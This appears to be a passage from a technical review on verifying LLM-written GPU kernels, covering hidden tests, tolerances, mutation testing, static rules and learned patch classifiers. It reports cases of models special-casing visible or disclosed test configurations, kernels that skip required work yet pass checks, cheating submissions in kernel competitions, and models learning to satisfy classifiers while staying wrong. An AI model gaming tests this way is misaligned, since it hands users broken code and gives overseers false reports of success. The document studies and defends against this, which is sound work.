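In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5 percent faster than the starting kernel on the visible configurations. In 16 of these searches (30 percent), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Only two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers there. Most of the others were correct but slow, and two had no room for improvement because the hardware was already at its limit.

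In one cryptographic task, every visible configuration had a degree of 2, and Opus 4.7 wrote a fast branch for that degree. The task description forbade hard-coding such values, and the kernel complied by reading the degree at run time and comparing it with 2. It ran 8.1 times as fast as the starting version with a degree of 2, but 0.9 times as fast with a degree of 3.

One of the two wrong kernels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 36.5 times as fast on the visible configurations, but it had a slightly wrong constant in a branch that none of them reached. As with KLEE's tests for the median program, right answers on the visible cases gave no information about that branch.

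Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote special branches for it. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the disclosure, and the branches that depended on it disappeared when it was removed. On one task, GPT-5.5's speedup on the held-out case fell from 2.31 to 0.68, so the earlier speedup had come from the disclosure. On another task, GPT-5.5 still covered the held-out width of 32 bytes without the disclosure, because 32 bytes is a standard size in cryptography.

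A secret test is of little use if its value is easy to guess. Sizes of 192 and 1,536 worked better because the models had optimised for powers of two. The rates are rough, since Gallego ran most searches once and used one type of chip, but the examples clearly show how recognition works.

### When hidden tests stop being hidden

The four versions in *KernelBench-Verified* are public and never change, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate them. Exploiting this would be easy for ReLU. Zhu and colleagues warn that testing ReLU only on negative inputs reveals nothing, because the answer is always zero. Each of the four versions contains numbers of only one sign, so a kernel could check the sign of the first number and return the input unchanged if it is positive, or all zeros if it is negative. That kernel would pass every version but fail on any array with mixed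 signs. Scaling Intelligence Lab's optional test generator would expose it when drawing from distributions that mix signs, such as the normal distribution.

Hidden tests also lose their value when their results influence the next attempt. If a training run computes the reward from hidden tests, they become ordinary training tests, even if the model never sees the inputs. The students in Davis and the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested overfitted to tests they could not see. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about models that revise a kernel after learning which hidden version it failed.

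Gallego gives a bound on how much a reused set of tests can overstate a score:

r = B × √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

N is the number of independently drawn test cases, k is the number of yes-or-no results the search received, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true score by at most r.

With β = 5 percent, a search with three test cases and ten yes-or-no results gives an r of 1.33 times the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 cases, or about 35,000 for a training run that received 1,000 results on one problem. The bound is a worst-case limit, and most searches will overfit less. But it covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests.

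To avoid reusing tests, kernel developers can draw new input values from several distributions for every training attempt and keep other distributions and unusual shapes for a final check. Zhang and colleagues also suggest having a language model read each finished kernel, identify its assumptions about its inputs, and write tests that violate them. If developers use the results of the final check to change the training, they need new tests for the next measurement.

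## Larger generated test suites for accepted kernels

The hidden inputs in *KernelBench-Verified* differ from the originals only in scale and sign. Other researchers have retested kernels on far more varied inputs, including odd array sizes, 16-bit numbers and infinities. The reference implementation provides the correct outputs for all these inputs. Some researchers run it in double precision (64 bits per number instead of 32) so that its rounding error hardly matters.

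When a reference implementation is available, the oracle problem of program repair reduces to deciding which inputs are valid, how much error to allow, and what the kernel is supposed to support. The failure rate among kernels that had already passed a simpler check ranges from 9 to 91 percent, depending on these decisions.

### Planted bugs and awkward array sizes

In June 2026, Dipankar Sarkar of Arizona State University published *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, which reports a trial of a testing method on 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar had planted a bug in each of the other nine to imitate mistakes that language models make when they copy a formula, such as forgetting a square root. The tests used randomly generated array sizes and values, and a double-precision reference supplied the correct outputs. With 30 tests for each kernel and number format,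 the method caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels.

As Sarkar points out, the trial gives no failure rate for kernels that models actually write. The bugs were also easy to catch. Sarkar reports that a conventional check at a single shape accepts all nine, but this is hard to believe for some of them, since a GELU kernel without its factor of ½, for example, returns twice the right answer. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) later ran eleven testing methods on an enlarged set with ten bugs, and every method caught all ten, including a method that used only five random inputs.

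*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), a follow-up, is more informative because it compares different kinds of input. Sarkar ran the 10 buggy kernels and 16 correct ones eight times with each kind. Some inputs contained infinities or NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for undefined calculations such as 0/0.

| Inputs | Runs of buggy kernels flagged | Runs of correct kernels flagged |
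|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values, lengths of 128, 256 or 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Ordinary values, lengths of 1, 3 or 7 | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

The short lengths helped most with two softmax bugs of the same type. A GPU kernel usually processes a row in blocks whose length is a power of two. A row of three numbers in a block of four leaves one position empty, and the kernel has to fill it with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. A buggy kernel fills it with 0, whose exponential is 1. If the row contains three zeros, each output should be 1/3, but the buggy kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 fills its blocks exactly, so the bug has no effect. The longer lengths exposed neither bug, while the short ones exposed one in 100 percent of runs and the other in 62 percent.

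The checker caused the false alarms in the last two rows by counting every NaN in the output as a failure, even if the reference returned NaN in the same place. Until someone fixes this, Sarkar recommends using short arrays for automatic checks and testing extreme values only on kernels that a person is reviewing.

### Mutation testing

Ten planted bugs are too few to measure how well a test suite catches faults. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, plants bugs automatically. A program makes many copies of correct code, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign or a loop that stops one step early. The test suite is then scored by the share of faulty copies it catches. Repair tools make similar edits to code but keep the ones that pass the tests.

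A kernel with a planted fault can pass every test because the tests miss the fault or because the change doesn't affect any output. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. To separate the two cases as far as they could, they counted only the 7,384 faults they had exposed with at least one valid input.

KernelBench's five random inputs, with a tolerance of 10⁻², missed 16.9 percent of these planted faults. They missed 8.7 percent of arithmetic faults, 22.9 percent of faults at the edges of arrays or blocks, 27.8 percent of faults in thread synchronisation, and 78.6 percent of faults that reduce precision. The mix of planted faults may differ from the mix of real ones, so these figures are better for comparing test suites than for estimating how many accepted kernels are wrong.

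Du and colleagues had recorded which inputs expose which faults, so they could look for the smallest set of inputs that catches the most faults. Two inputs per task caught 98.0 percent of the faults, compared with 83.1 percent for the five official inputs. When they chose the inputs using half the faults and tested them on the other half, two inputs still caught 94.8 percent. For most tasks, the best pair was one ordinary random input and one designed to expose a particular weakness.

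They also had a language model write test inputs for 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed. When the prompt only warned that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model's inputs caught 42.9 percent of the faults. When the prompt listed typical kinds of fault and safe value ranges, they caught 61.0 percent, although the model also had more attempts in this setting. When the prompt showed examples of the actual faulty code, they caught 57.3 percent, apparently because the model tailored its inputs to those examples.

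### Choosing tests for a new kernel

Nobody can plant a fault in a new kernel and know what the tests should find, since the kernel may already be wrong. Li, Song and colleagues therefore planted 1,646 faults in 90 older kernels and recorded which kinds of test exposed which kinds of fault. Five random inputs missed 77 of the 616 faults that had a demonstrable effect, or 12.5 percent. Special patterns of input values exposed 69 of those 77. For each kind of fault f and each kind of test t, they then computed a score:

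q(f, t) = (faults of kind f that t exposed) / (faults of kind f on which t gave a clear result)

Li and colleagues' program searches a new kernel's source code for places where each kind of fault could occur, such as a loop limit or a synchronisation command. Of the 32 runs allowed, it uses up to 70 percent for the tests that score highest for those faults and the rest for general tests. They compared this directed suite with a fixed one, called the full suite, which contains 21 patterns of input values, such as very large numbers or only negative ones, along with tests in two 16-bit formats and a few other tests.

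The directed and full suites found failures in the same 692 of 838 published kernels, and the directed suite used 26 percent less GPU time. However, two simpler suites that didn't use the planted faults, one with boundary values and one with 16-bit numbers, together found the same 692, which weakens the case for using planted faults.

### How much error to allow

Legitimate rounding error depends on the input, so no fixed tolerance works everywhere. If a kernel adds 1,000,000, 0.03 and −1,000,000 in single precision from left to right, it loses the 0.03 and returns 0, because neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. If it adds the two large numbers first, it returns 0.03. Both orders are legitimate, but the results differ by about three times KernelBench's original tolerance. When the inputs are small and don't cancel, a seriously faulty kernel can pass at the same tolerance.

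Du and colleagues measured how large the inputs to one sum of 4,096 terms can get before a correct kernel fails. With inputs of mixed sign, it failed when they multiplied the inputs by 300. Inputs of a single sign could be much larger, because nothing cancels and the relative part of the tolerance grows with the sum. They had to reconstruct Sarkar's random generator from its published description, and tests using their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. They also identified two KernelBench tasks that no tolerance check can judge fairly, because PyTorch's own single-precision result differs from its double-precision result by more than the check allows.

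Loose tolerances also hide errors outside benchmarks. *Beyond atol and rtol* describes a test in vLLM, a library for running language models, that mostly allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5. The test missed a kernel that used the wrong memory position and corrupted its output. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two generated kernels that passed KernelBench's check without doing the required computation, because the correct outputs were smaller than the tolerance. No training had encouraged the model to do this.

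Tightening the tolerance can help as much as adding inputs. Du and colleagues report that the changes in *KernelBench-Verified* raised the detection rate for planted faults by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 points from the hidden inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance.

Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, proposes setting the tolerance by measurement. For each operation and number format, the rule is:

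tolerance = 1.5 × (95th percentile of the largest error in each run of a correct kernel)

The new tolerances were up to 2,184 times as strict as the hand-picked ones. For attention in 16-bit numbers, the limit fell from 0.05 to about 0.00002. With the new tolerances, Sarkar's checker caught 82.4 percent of buggy runs, up from 73.2 percent, mostly because it caught more of the softmax bugs. False alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels, or 1.1 percent.

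That false-alarm rate is probably too low, because Sarkar measured it on the same runs used to set the tolerances. *Beyond atol and rtol* reports that the rule flagged between 31 and 41 percent of later runs of correct kernels from three open-source libraries. Part of the problem was the PyTorch reference, which ran in the same 16-bit format as the kernel. In one example from the paper, the kernel's answer was accurate to within 0.01 percent, while PyTorch's was off by 24 percent.

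The paper's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for every number in the output. A developer writes the reference and notes where the kernel rounds and to which format. The tool then follows the possible rounding errors through each step for the actual inputs. In the sum above, it would allow a large error because the terms are large, even though the answer is small. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults on one GPU, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs. The developer still has to decide how much rounding the kernel may do, so the tolerance still depends partly on what the kernel is supposed to support.

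### Twelve checks on the Dr. Kernel release

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, retested 2,638 Triton kernels from the public training data for Dr. Kernel. These appear to be examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, so their failure rate is weak evidence about the trained model. The data do not label kernels as correct or incorrect, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if the data recorded a speedup for it.

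Ten of the paper's twelve checks apply to these kernels. The checks cover extreme values, other shapes, 16-bit numbers, repeated runs, and inputs with NaN or infinity at known positions. Of the kernels, 62.1 percent failed at least one check. On varied inputs of the original shape, 608 kernels returned wrong values, and 420 failed on a new shape.

Shah and Shrestha put most weight on a narrower figure of 39.5 percent, or 1,043 kernels, whose failures involve no tolerance. Of these, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity. Without that check, 229 kernels remain, or 8.7 percent:

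- 126 gave different outputs in five identical runs;
- 62 failed to run;
- 25 returned the same piece of memory on different calls, so a later result could overwrite an earlier one;
- 16 caused a CUDA error.

The reused memory is a clear defect. One matrix multiplication in this group had a recorded speedup of 4.04, which Shah and Shrestha attribute to the reuse. The 126 varying kernels are more debatable, because the check requires identical bytes. A parallel program that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive gives slightly different sums each time, and some of PyTorch's own routines also do this. Without those 126, the figure is 3.9 percent.

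The narrow figure leaves out wrong values on varied inputs, so it doesn't mean that 96 percent of the kernels are correct. KernelBench's usual check accepted 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels, and 1,487 of those failed at least one of Shah and Shrestha's checks. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of these disputed cases by hand. Sixteen were plainly broken, eight depended on the tolerance, and seven were out of scope. The 62.1 percent is therefore probably too high, but the standard check clearly accepts many broken kernels.

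### 838 released CUDA kernels

Li, Song and colleagues drew their 838 kernels from three public collections: CUDA-L1, the AI CUDA Engineer and a set of samples from KernelBench's developers. Their oracle was the reference's output on the same inputs, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in single precision. When tested on five random inputs, 177 kernels failed and 548 passed. They could not judge the other 113, mostly because the test program could not give the kernel and the reference the same weights.

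Testing with up to 32 random inputs revealed failures in 179 kernels, only two more than testing with five. The full suite revealed failures in 692. The table shows the combined results of all the testing methods for the 548 kernels that passed on five random inputs.

| Collection | Accepted | Failure in single precision | Failure only in 16-bit formats | Found only by outside tools | No failure found |
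|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | 54 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 33 |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 71 | 24 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelBench samples | 423 | 103 | 311 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 548 | 136 (25%) | 362 (66%) | 12 (2%) | 38 (7%) |

The 136 single-precision failures vary in seriousness. One is CUDA-L1's program for the ReLU task that GPT-5.5 also exploited. It calls a PyTorch function that overwrites the input array with the result. The returned values are correct, and the overwriting changes nothing on the original inputs, which contain no negative numbers. With negative inputs, it would corrupt the data for any other part of a network that uses the same array.

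Another CUDA-L1 program adds 10⁻¹² before dividing, so for extremely small inputs its infinities appear in different places from the reference's. Many programmers would consider the addition an improvement. A third program exceeded the tolerance on 403 of 277 million outputs, and its largest error was about 0.0002.

Some of the 136 kernels may be correct. When Li and colleagues ran the full suite on the 16 correct kernels from Sarkar's collection, it flagged seven, all on numbers close to the largest that single precision can represent. The directed suite flagged two of the 16. Five random inputs and several other methods flagged none. So although 25 percent of accepted kernels had a recorded discrepancy, the share with a real bug could be considerably lower.

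Adding test inputs also cannot reveal bugs in code that never runs. One program for the image network MobileNet passed all 24 tests, although its main function calls only PyTorch and never uses the program's custom kernel. When Li and colleagues connected the kernel, it returned an array of the wrong shape.

### Three estimates for the AI CUDA Engineer

Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 kernels from Sakana's archive, all for single operations. All of them failed a precision check because they accept only single-precision numbers. Forty-three (20.2 percent) also failed a check unrelated to precision, 37 of them on a new shape. Only one returned a wrong value on varied inputs of the original shape. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their sample of 71 kernels. All 71 failed when 16-bit formats were counted, and 24 (34 percent) failed in single precision.

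In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) analyzed kernels algebraically instead of running them on chosen inputs (a later section covers the method). They examined 6,988 archive kernels that were for short sequences of operations and had been marked correct, and found that 600 (8.6 percent) compute the wrong function at the original shape. This estimate is the easiest to interpret because it ignores rounding and requires no other shape or number format, although some of the inputs that expose the bugs may never occur in practice.

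### Whether NaN handling and low precision count

A kernel's description seldom specifies what the kernel has to support. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) gives the example of an attention kernel for FP8, a family of 8-bit number formats. That description doesn't specify which FP8 format the kernel takes, how precisely it adds intermediate results or which shapes it accepts. Two such kernels can produce different results without either containing a bug. Veit proposes a written contract for each kernel that states the valid inputs, the tolerance and the reference. Shah and Shrestha based their checks on this proposal, but the kernels they tested had no such contracts.

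Shah and Shrestha argue that the PyTorch program is the specification, because each kernel is supposed to replace it. If PyTorch returns NaN and the kernel returns 0, the replacement has changed the program's behaviour. NaN is also a useful warning of errors, because it usually spreads through later calculations until someone notices. When Shah and Shrestha trained a large model with one of their own kernels, a NaN around step 250 revealed that a quantity that should have shrunk was growing. A kernel that turned NaN into an ordinary number would have hidden the mistake.

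Shah and Shrestha concede that a kernel's author may never have intended it to handle such inputs. KernelBench's random inputs contain none. A kernel's output can also differ from PyTorch's because of the programming language. By default, Triton's maximum function ignores a NaN and returns the other number. A ReLU kernel written as the maximum of x and 0 is therefore right for every ordinary number but turns NaN into 0, where PyTorch returns NaN.

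There is a strong argument for passing NaN on in a kernel meant for a general-purpose library, since users rely on this to debug their models. The argument is weaker as a reason to fault kernels whose task never mentioned NaN. The 39.5 percent figure fairly measures how many kernels differ from PyTorch in these respects, but it is misleading as a rate of wrong calculations.

Support for 16-bit numbers raises a similar question. PyTorch's version accepts them, and neural networks now commonly store their weights and intermediate results in 16-bit formats. Li and colleagues tried replacing PyTorch code with the 838 kernels, inside a network where possible. In single precision, 635 ran and agreed with the reference, but only seven did in FP16 and none in BF16, both 16-bit formats.

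Of the 362 kernels that failed only in 16-bit formats, 359 did not run, which a user would notice immediately. Li and colleagues treat these failures as limits on where a kernel can be used. That seems right, since they found no promise of 16-bit support from the publishers, and the KernelBench samples came from an evaluation in single precision. The other three kernels are more worrying because they ran and returned a wrong output, which may go unnoticed for months.

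### What a training run can afford

A training run has to check every attempt, so the GPU time a suite takes matters more than in a one-off audit. The table shows the average GPU time per kernel, calculated from Li and colleagues' records. Testing stops at the first failure, which lowers the average for suites that find more failures.

| Suite | Kernels with any failure (of 838) | With a single-precision failure | GPU time per kernel |
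|---|---|---|---|
| Five random inputs | 177 | 177 | 89 s |
| Up to 32 random inputs | 179 | 179 | 313 s |
| Boundary values | 309 | 309 | 412 s |
| Directed suite | 692 | 297 | 207 s |
| Full suite | 692 | 313 | 280 s |

At these rates, a run that checks 100,000 kernels would need about 2,500 GPU-hours with five random inputs and 7,800 with the full suite. Most of this time is probably overhead, since a kernel often finishes in milliseconds but its first test took around 50 seconds and later ones several seconds each. Du and colleagues cut compile time per kernel from about 200 seconds to 0.084 seconds by using Nvidia's runtime compiler instead of PyTorch's standard route. Better tolerances need not add much time either. Numoracle's check typically takes about 83 times as long as the kernel, and KernelBench already runs each kernel 100 times to measure its speed.

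Choosing test inputs carefully saves more time than faster hardware would. Du and colleagues' two chosen inputs catch more planted faults than five random ones, so a stronger reward can take less compute than the usual one. A model could learn to recognise two fixed inputs, but the training program could keep the pattern, such as one very large value in the last row, and draw new numbers each time. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a checker that saves time by stopping at the first failure. It analyses the code, compiles it, compares outputs and measures speed, in that order.

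Shah and Shrestha used their own checks as a reward, giving credit for speed only if a kernel passed all of them. In 320 attempts by a model to edit existing kernels, 208 edits could not be applied, 52 passed without making the kernel faster, and the checks caught 37 that broke it. The remaining 23 failed for other reasons. As far as the checks could show, no wrong kernel earned a speed bonus, but the model didn't find any improvements either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn well under such a strict reward.

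False alarms do more harm in a reward than in an audit, because nobody reviews individual failures during training. If a suite always rejects correct kernels that add numbers in an efficient order, training will steer the model away from that order. A reward should therefore use awkward shapes and moderate values of mixed sign, and test NaN or 16-bit inputs only if the task asks for them. Near-overflow values are better kept for audits of finished kernels, where someone can check whether a failure is real.

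## Detecting wrong code by reading it

Tests find errors only in code they run, and running many tests on every kernel takes GPU time. A checker that reads the program needs no new inputs and no expected outputs. Repair researchers have built such checkers since at least 2016, first as hand-written rules and later as classifiers trained on labelled patches.

### Rules against suspicious edits

Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), read the wrong patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for GenProg's benchmark. They turned the most common edits into seven prohibitions. A repair tool may not:

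1. delete a return, an exit, an assertion or a call to an error function;
2. delete an if statement, a switch or a loop;
3. delete the only statement in a block;
4. delete an assignment to a variable that a later if statement checks;
5. delete the update of a loop counter;
6. insert a return or a jump anywhere except at the end of a block;
7. insert a condition that is always true or always false.

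These rules forbid most of what Kali, the deletion tool, can do. They need no training data, and a tool can apply them before running any tests.

Tan and colleagues added the rules to GenProg and SPR and reran both on 86 bugs. The number of wrong patches barely fell, from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. The rules left 26 of GenProg's 76 patches unchanged, and for four bugs GenProg no longer found any patch. For the other 46, it found a different patch that passed the tests but was still wrong, though 19 of the new patches removed less functionality than the patches they replaced. The search was about 1.4 times as fast when it found the same patch.

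GenProg lost one of its three correct patches because the right fix for a PHP bug was to delete an if statement. Banning all deletions worked less well than the seven rules. A version of GenProg that could not delete anything sometimes inserted an early return, which skips code instead of deleting it.

### Reading and testing compared on the same patches

*Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2020) applied twelve methods to 902 patches for bugs in Defects4J, 654 of them wrong and 248 correct. It reports each method's recall, the share of wrong patches it rejects, and its precision, the share of rejected patches that are wrong. Precision is easy to misread here because a method that rejected every patch would have a precision of 73 percent, the share of all patches that are wrong. The table therefore also shows the share of correct patches rejected, calculated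 from the published counts.

| Method | Recall | Correct patches rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Seven rules (anti-patterns) | 33% | 15% | 86% |
| S3, untrained similarity score | 79% | 54% | 79% |
| Classifier on eight similarity features | 89% | 35% | 87% |
| ODS, classifier on 202 features | 95% | 27% | 90% |
| PATCH-SIM (compares execution traces) | 39% | 22% | 83% |
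| EvoSuite tests from the developers' fix | 54% | 1% | 99% |

The ODS figures come from a later paper that used the same patches. S3 measures how much a patch changes the code and where it moves variables, assuming that correct patches change little. Its result is poor but still overstates how well it works, because Wang and colleagues set its cut-off using the known number of correct patches. They also trained a classifier made of decision trees on eight such features. It caught more wrong patches than any of the test-based methods but rejected over a third of the correct ones.

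Similarity features miss small edits that change the meaning of the code. One wrong patch for a Java text library replaced `ch == 'y'` with `ch <= 'y'`, which left the statement almost identical. For that library, six of the eight features did not differ significantly between correct and wrong patches.

Combining methods reduced the false alarms. Wang and colleagues rejected a patch only if at least two of three methods (the classifier, PATCH-SIM and the seven rules) flagged it as wrong. This rejected 12 percent of the correct patches and 52 percent of the wrong ones.

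### Patches from unfamiliar tools

*Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes ODS, a system for detecting wrong patches. ODS parses the buggy and patched programs, compares their structure and describes the difference with 202 features. Of these, 150 record the operators, variables and kinds of statement in the changed code and the few statements on either side. Another 26 record common repair patterns, such as wrapping a statement in an if, and the last 26 describe the surrounding code. A model made of many decision trees then estimates the probability that the patch is wrong.

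For the result in the table, Ye and colleagues repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the 902 patches and tested on the rest. The test patches therefore came from the same tools as the training patches, and were often for the same bugs. In a harder experiment, they trained on the patches from all but one tool and tested on the patches from the remaining tool. ODS then missed 134 of the 654 wrong patches, up from 34. Averaged over the 19 tools, precision was 86.3 percent and recall was 80.6 percent, but recall was only 40 percent for SimFix and 32 percent for SequenceR.

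SequenceR uses a neural network to write fixes, which makes it the tool in this collection most like a language model. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven rules caught only 7 percent of SequenceR's wrong patches, compared with 48 percent of those from GenProg and similar tools. Tan and colleagues had derived the rules from older tools, and a neural network makes different mistakes.

Ye and colleagues also tested ODS on projects missing from its training data, using 8,299 wrong patches from repair tools and 2,003 fixes by human developers. Precision was 94.7 percent and recall 70.0 percent, and ODS rejected 19 percent of the correct patches. Because only the correct patches were written by people, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise human style. Ye and colleagues used generated tests to identify the wrong patches, so the recall figure covers errors that tests can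 expose and is little evidence of how well ODS detects the ones that tests miss.

The main advantage of ODS is speed. After about ten hours of preparation, it takes 13 seconds per patch, compared with about 30 minutes for PATCH-SIM.

### Adding the developers' fix

Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Invalidator*, combine reading with properties inferred from the existing tests. Their method runs the buggy program, the patched program and the developers' fix on these tests. A tool called Daikon records what was true in every run, for example that one variable was never smaller than another. Invalidator rejects a patch in either of two cases:

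- the patched program lacks a property that the buggy and fixed programs share on passing tests;
- the patched program keeps a property that the buggy program has on failing tests but the fixed program does not.

One bug could make an optimisation routine in a Java maths library loop forever. Kali's patch inserted a return statement that ended the loop after one iteration. Daikon had recorded that the iteration count increases during a call in both the buggy and fixed programs. For Kali's version, it recorded that the count increases by exactly one, so Invalidator rejected the patch. Invalidator was right to reject it, but the patch still satisfies the original property, since a count that rises by one also increases. Because Invalidator compares the recorded properties, it could reject a correct patch for the same reason.

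If neither rule applies, a classifier compares the text of the three programs using CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. Le-Cong and colleagues trained the classifier on 671 patches and tested the whole method on the 139 patches from PATCH-SIM's evaluation. Precision was 97 percent and recall 79 percent, with three of 30 correct patches rejected. Both sets include patches from Nopol and Kali, so the result does not measure performance on patches from unfamiliar tools. Invalidator is slow for a method that generates no tests. *PatchZero* (2023), which describes a language model that judges patches, reports that Invalidator took five hours to infer the properties and then seven minutes per patch.

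The classifier caught 68 percent of the wrong patches when given the developers' fix and 33 percent without it. These results are more relevant to kernels because anyone reading a kernel can use the reference implementation in place of the fix.

### Learned representations of code

Later classifiers use neural networks that learn their own features. Renaming a variable can change how these networks classify a patch. For *ComPass*, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a language model to represent equivalent versions of code similarly, using 485,106 pieces of code and about 1.2 million rewritten versions, for example with a for loop turned into a while loop. They then trained it to classify 2,274 labelled patches from more than 30 repair tools, along with rewritten copies of those patches.

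ComPass reached a precision of 87.5 percent and a recall of 88.7 percent. These figures imply that about half the patches were wrong and that ComPass rejected about 12 percent of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues report that it also outperformed its competitors on unfamiliar projects. If the same tools supplied patches for all the projects, this test is easier than one using patches from an unfamiliar tool.

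More elaborate representations of code have brought only small gains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, trained more than 500 classifiers on the same 2,274 patches. The best classifier for each representation was right 80.4 percent of the time with word frequencies, 82.5 percent with sequences of words and symbols, 82.9 percent with syntax trees, and 83.7 percent with graphs that also show how data and control move through the program. One likely reason the gains are small is that the code alone often doesn't show what the developers wanted.

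### Rules and speed limits for kernels

In January 2026, KernelBench's maintainers added a static checker that searches a kernel's source code for known ways of avoiding the task. It looks for programs that wrap PyTorch, inherit the reference's code or fall back on PyTorch when the kernel fails. It can also forbid particular PyTorch operations and require features of CUDA or another kernel language. Many of the patterns come from experience training Kevin. The maintainers warn that their list is incomplete and does not replace checks on the running program.

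A text search can show that a kernel is present but not that the program uses its result. *KernelGenBench* (2026) therefore follows its scan for forbidden calls with a "ghost replay", which runs the program, replaces the Triton kernel with one that does nothing, and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the kernel never ran or the program ignored its output. The replay would not detect a kernel that only copies PyTorch's answer into a new array, because removing the copy changes the output.

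Another check compares a kernel's measured time with the least time the hardware would need:

minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU. This takes about 137 billion operations and moves roughly 100 million bytes. At the GPU's peak rates, the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds and the memory traffic about 0.03. A kernel measured at 0.05 milliseconds cannot have done the full multiplication.

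The limit must be based on the work the task requires. If one of the matrices is diagonal, a correct kernel can skip nearly all the arithmetic, and a limit calculated from the reference's full multiplication would wrongly flag it as a hack. A generous limit avoids such mistakes but catches fewer hacks.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these methods to protect KernelBot, a platform for open GPU kernel-writing competitions whose evaluation code is public. Experts wrote KernelGuard's first rules, and a conservative speed limit catches physically impossible results. A language model also checks for cheating, and the system turns its high-confidence findings into new fixed rules, which take less compute to run and which people can inspect.

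In three competitions for AMD hardware, hacks made up 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 percent) before KernelGuard was introduced and 152 of 40,998 (0.37 percent) afterwards. The drop is large, but these counts don't give KernelGuard's error rate. They include only hacks that someone recognised, and some participants may have switched to hacks that nobody recognised. They also don't measure how many legitimate kernels KernelGuard rejected.

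### What a rule can recognise

Rules work better against kernels that avoid the task than against overfitted patches. Deleting an if statement is sometimes the right repair, so a rule against it rejects some correct patches. But a benchmark that asks for a custom convolution can forbid calls to PyTorch's convolution, since no legitimate solution needs them.

A wrong calculation seldom contains code that a rule could forbid. Kimi K2.6's hinge loss kernel had one wrong index, so it used the target for the row instead of the column. Both indices are normal in kernel code, and only a comparison with the reference shows which is right. A rule against fixed shapes would catch GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, but it would also reject many legitimate kernels.

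The trained patch classifiers are harder to transfer to kernels. ODS depends on the difference between a buggy program and its patched version, which share most of their code, while a CUDA kernel and its PyTorch reference share almost none. A new classifier would need thousands of labelled kernels. A larger share of its rejections would also be false alarms, because accepted kernels are wrong less often than plausible patches. Of the kernels from Sakana's archive that Biberstein and colleagues examined, 8.6 percent were wrong. Among 1,000 such kernels, a classifier with ODS's error rates from the table would catch 82 of the 86 wrong ones but also reject about 243 correct ones, so about three in four rejections would be mistakes.

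### Classifiers as targets

All the error rates for patch classifiers were measured on patches that were not written to satisfy the classifier. When a classifier supplies part of a training reward, the model learns to write wrong kernels that the classifier accepts, so the measured recall no longer applies.

Of the patch studies, the experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closest to this situation. When their rules blocked one wrong patch, GenProg usually produced another that the rules allowed. A model in training could also reuse a workaround on later tasks. Kevin's developers saw a similar shift when they banned PyTorch's neural network modules and the model used PyTorch's functional operators instead.

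A learned classifier gives a model more ways to cheat. In the comparison of code representations, the text in a program's graph, including variable names, was more useful than the types of its parts. A model could therefore raise its score by changing names and style while leaving the calculation wrong. The training used for ComPass should help against renaming and the other rewrites it covers, but the tests used a fixed set of patches, which did not adapt to the classifier as a model's output could.

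Fixed rules can also be gamed, and developers often write them only after a hack has succeeded. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists the defences of recent kernel-writing systems. For example, CUDA-L1's developers made fixes after finding hacks in training, and CAKE has rules that grew out of failures.

### The case for model judges

A language model can read a kernel alongside its reference and judge it by what the program is supposed to do, which is not possible with a list of forbidden calls. In the audit of 453 kernels in *KernelBench-Verified*, model judges found the hinge-loss error, which none of the hidden inputs had exposed. A judge can also report hacks that nobody has listed, and Tehrani and colleagues allowed theirs to do this when they trained GPT-5.

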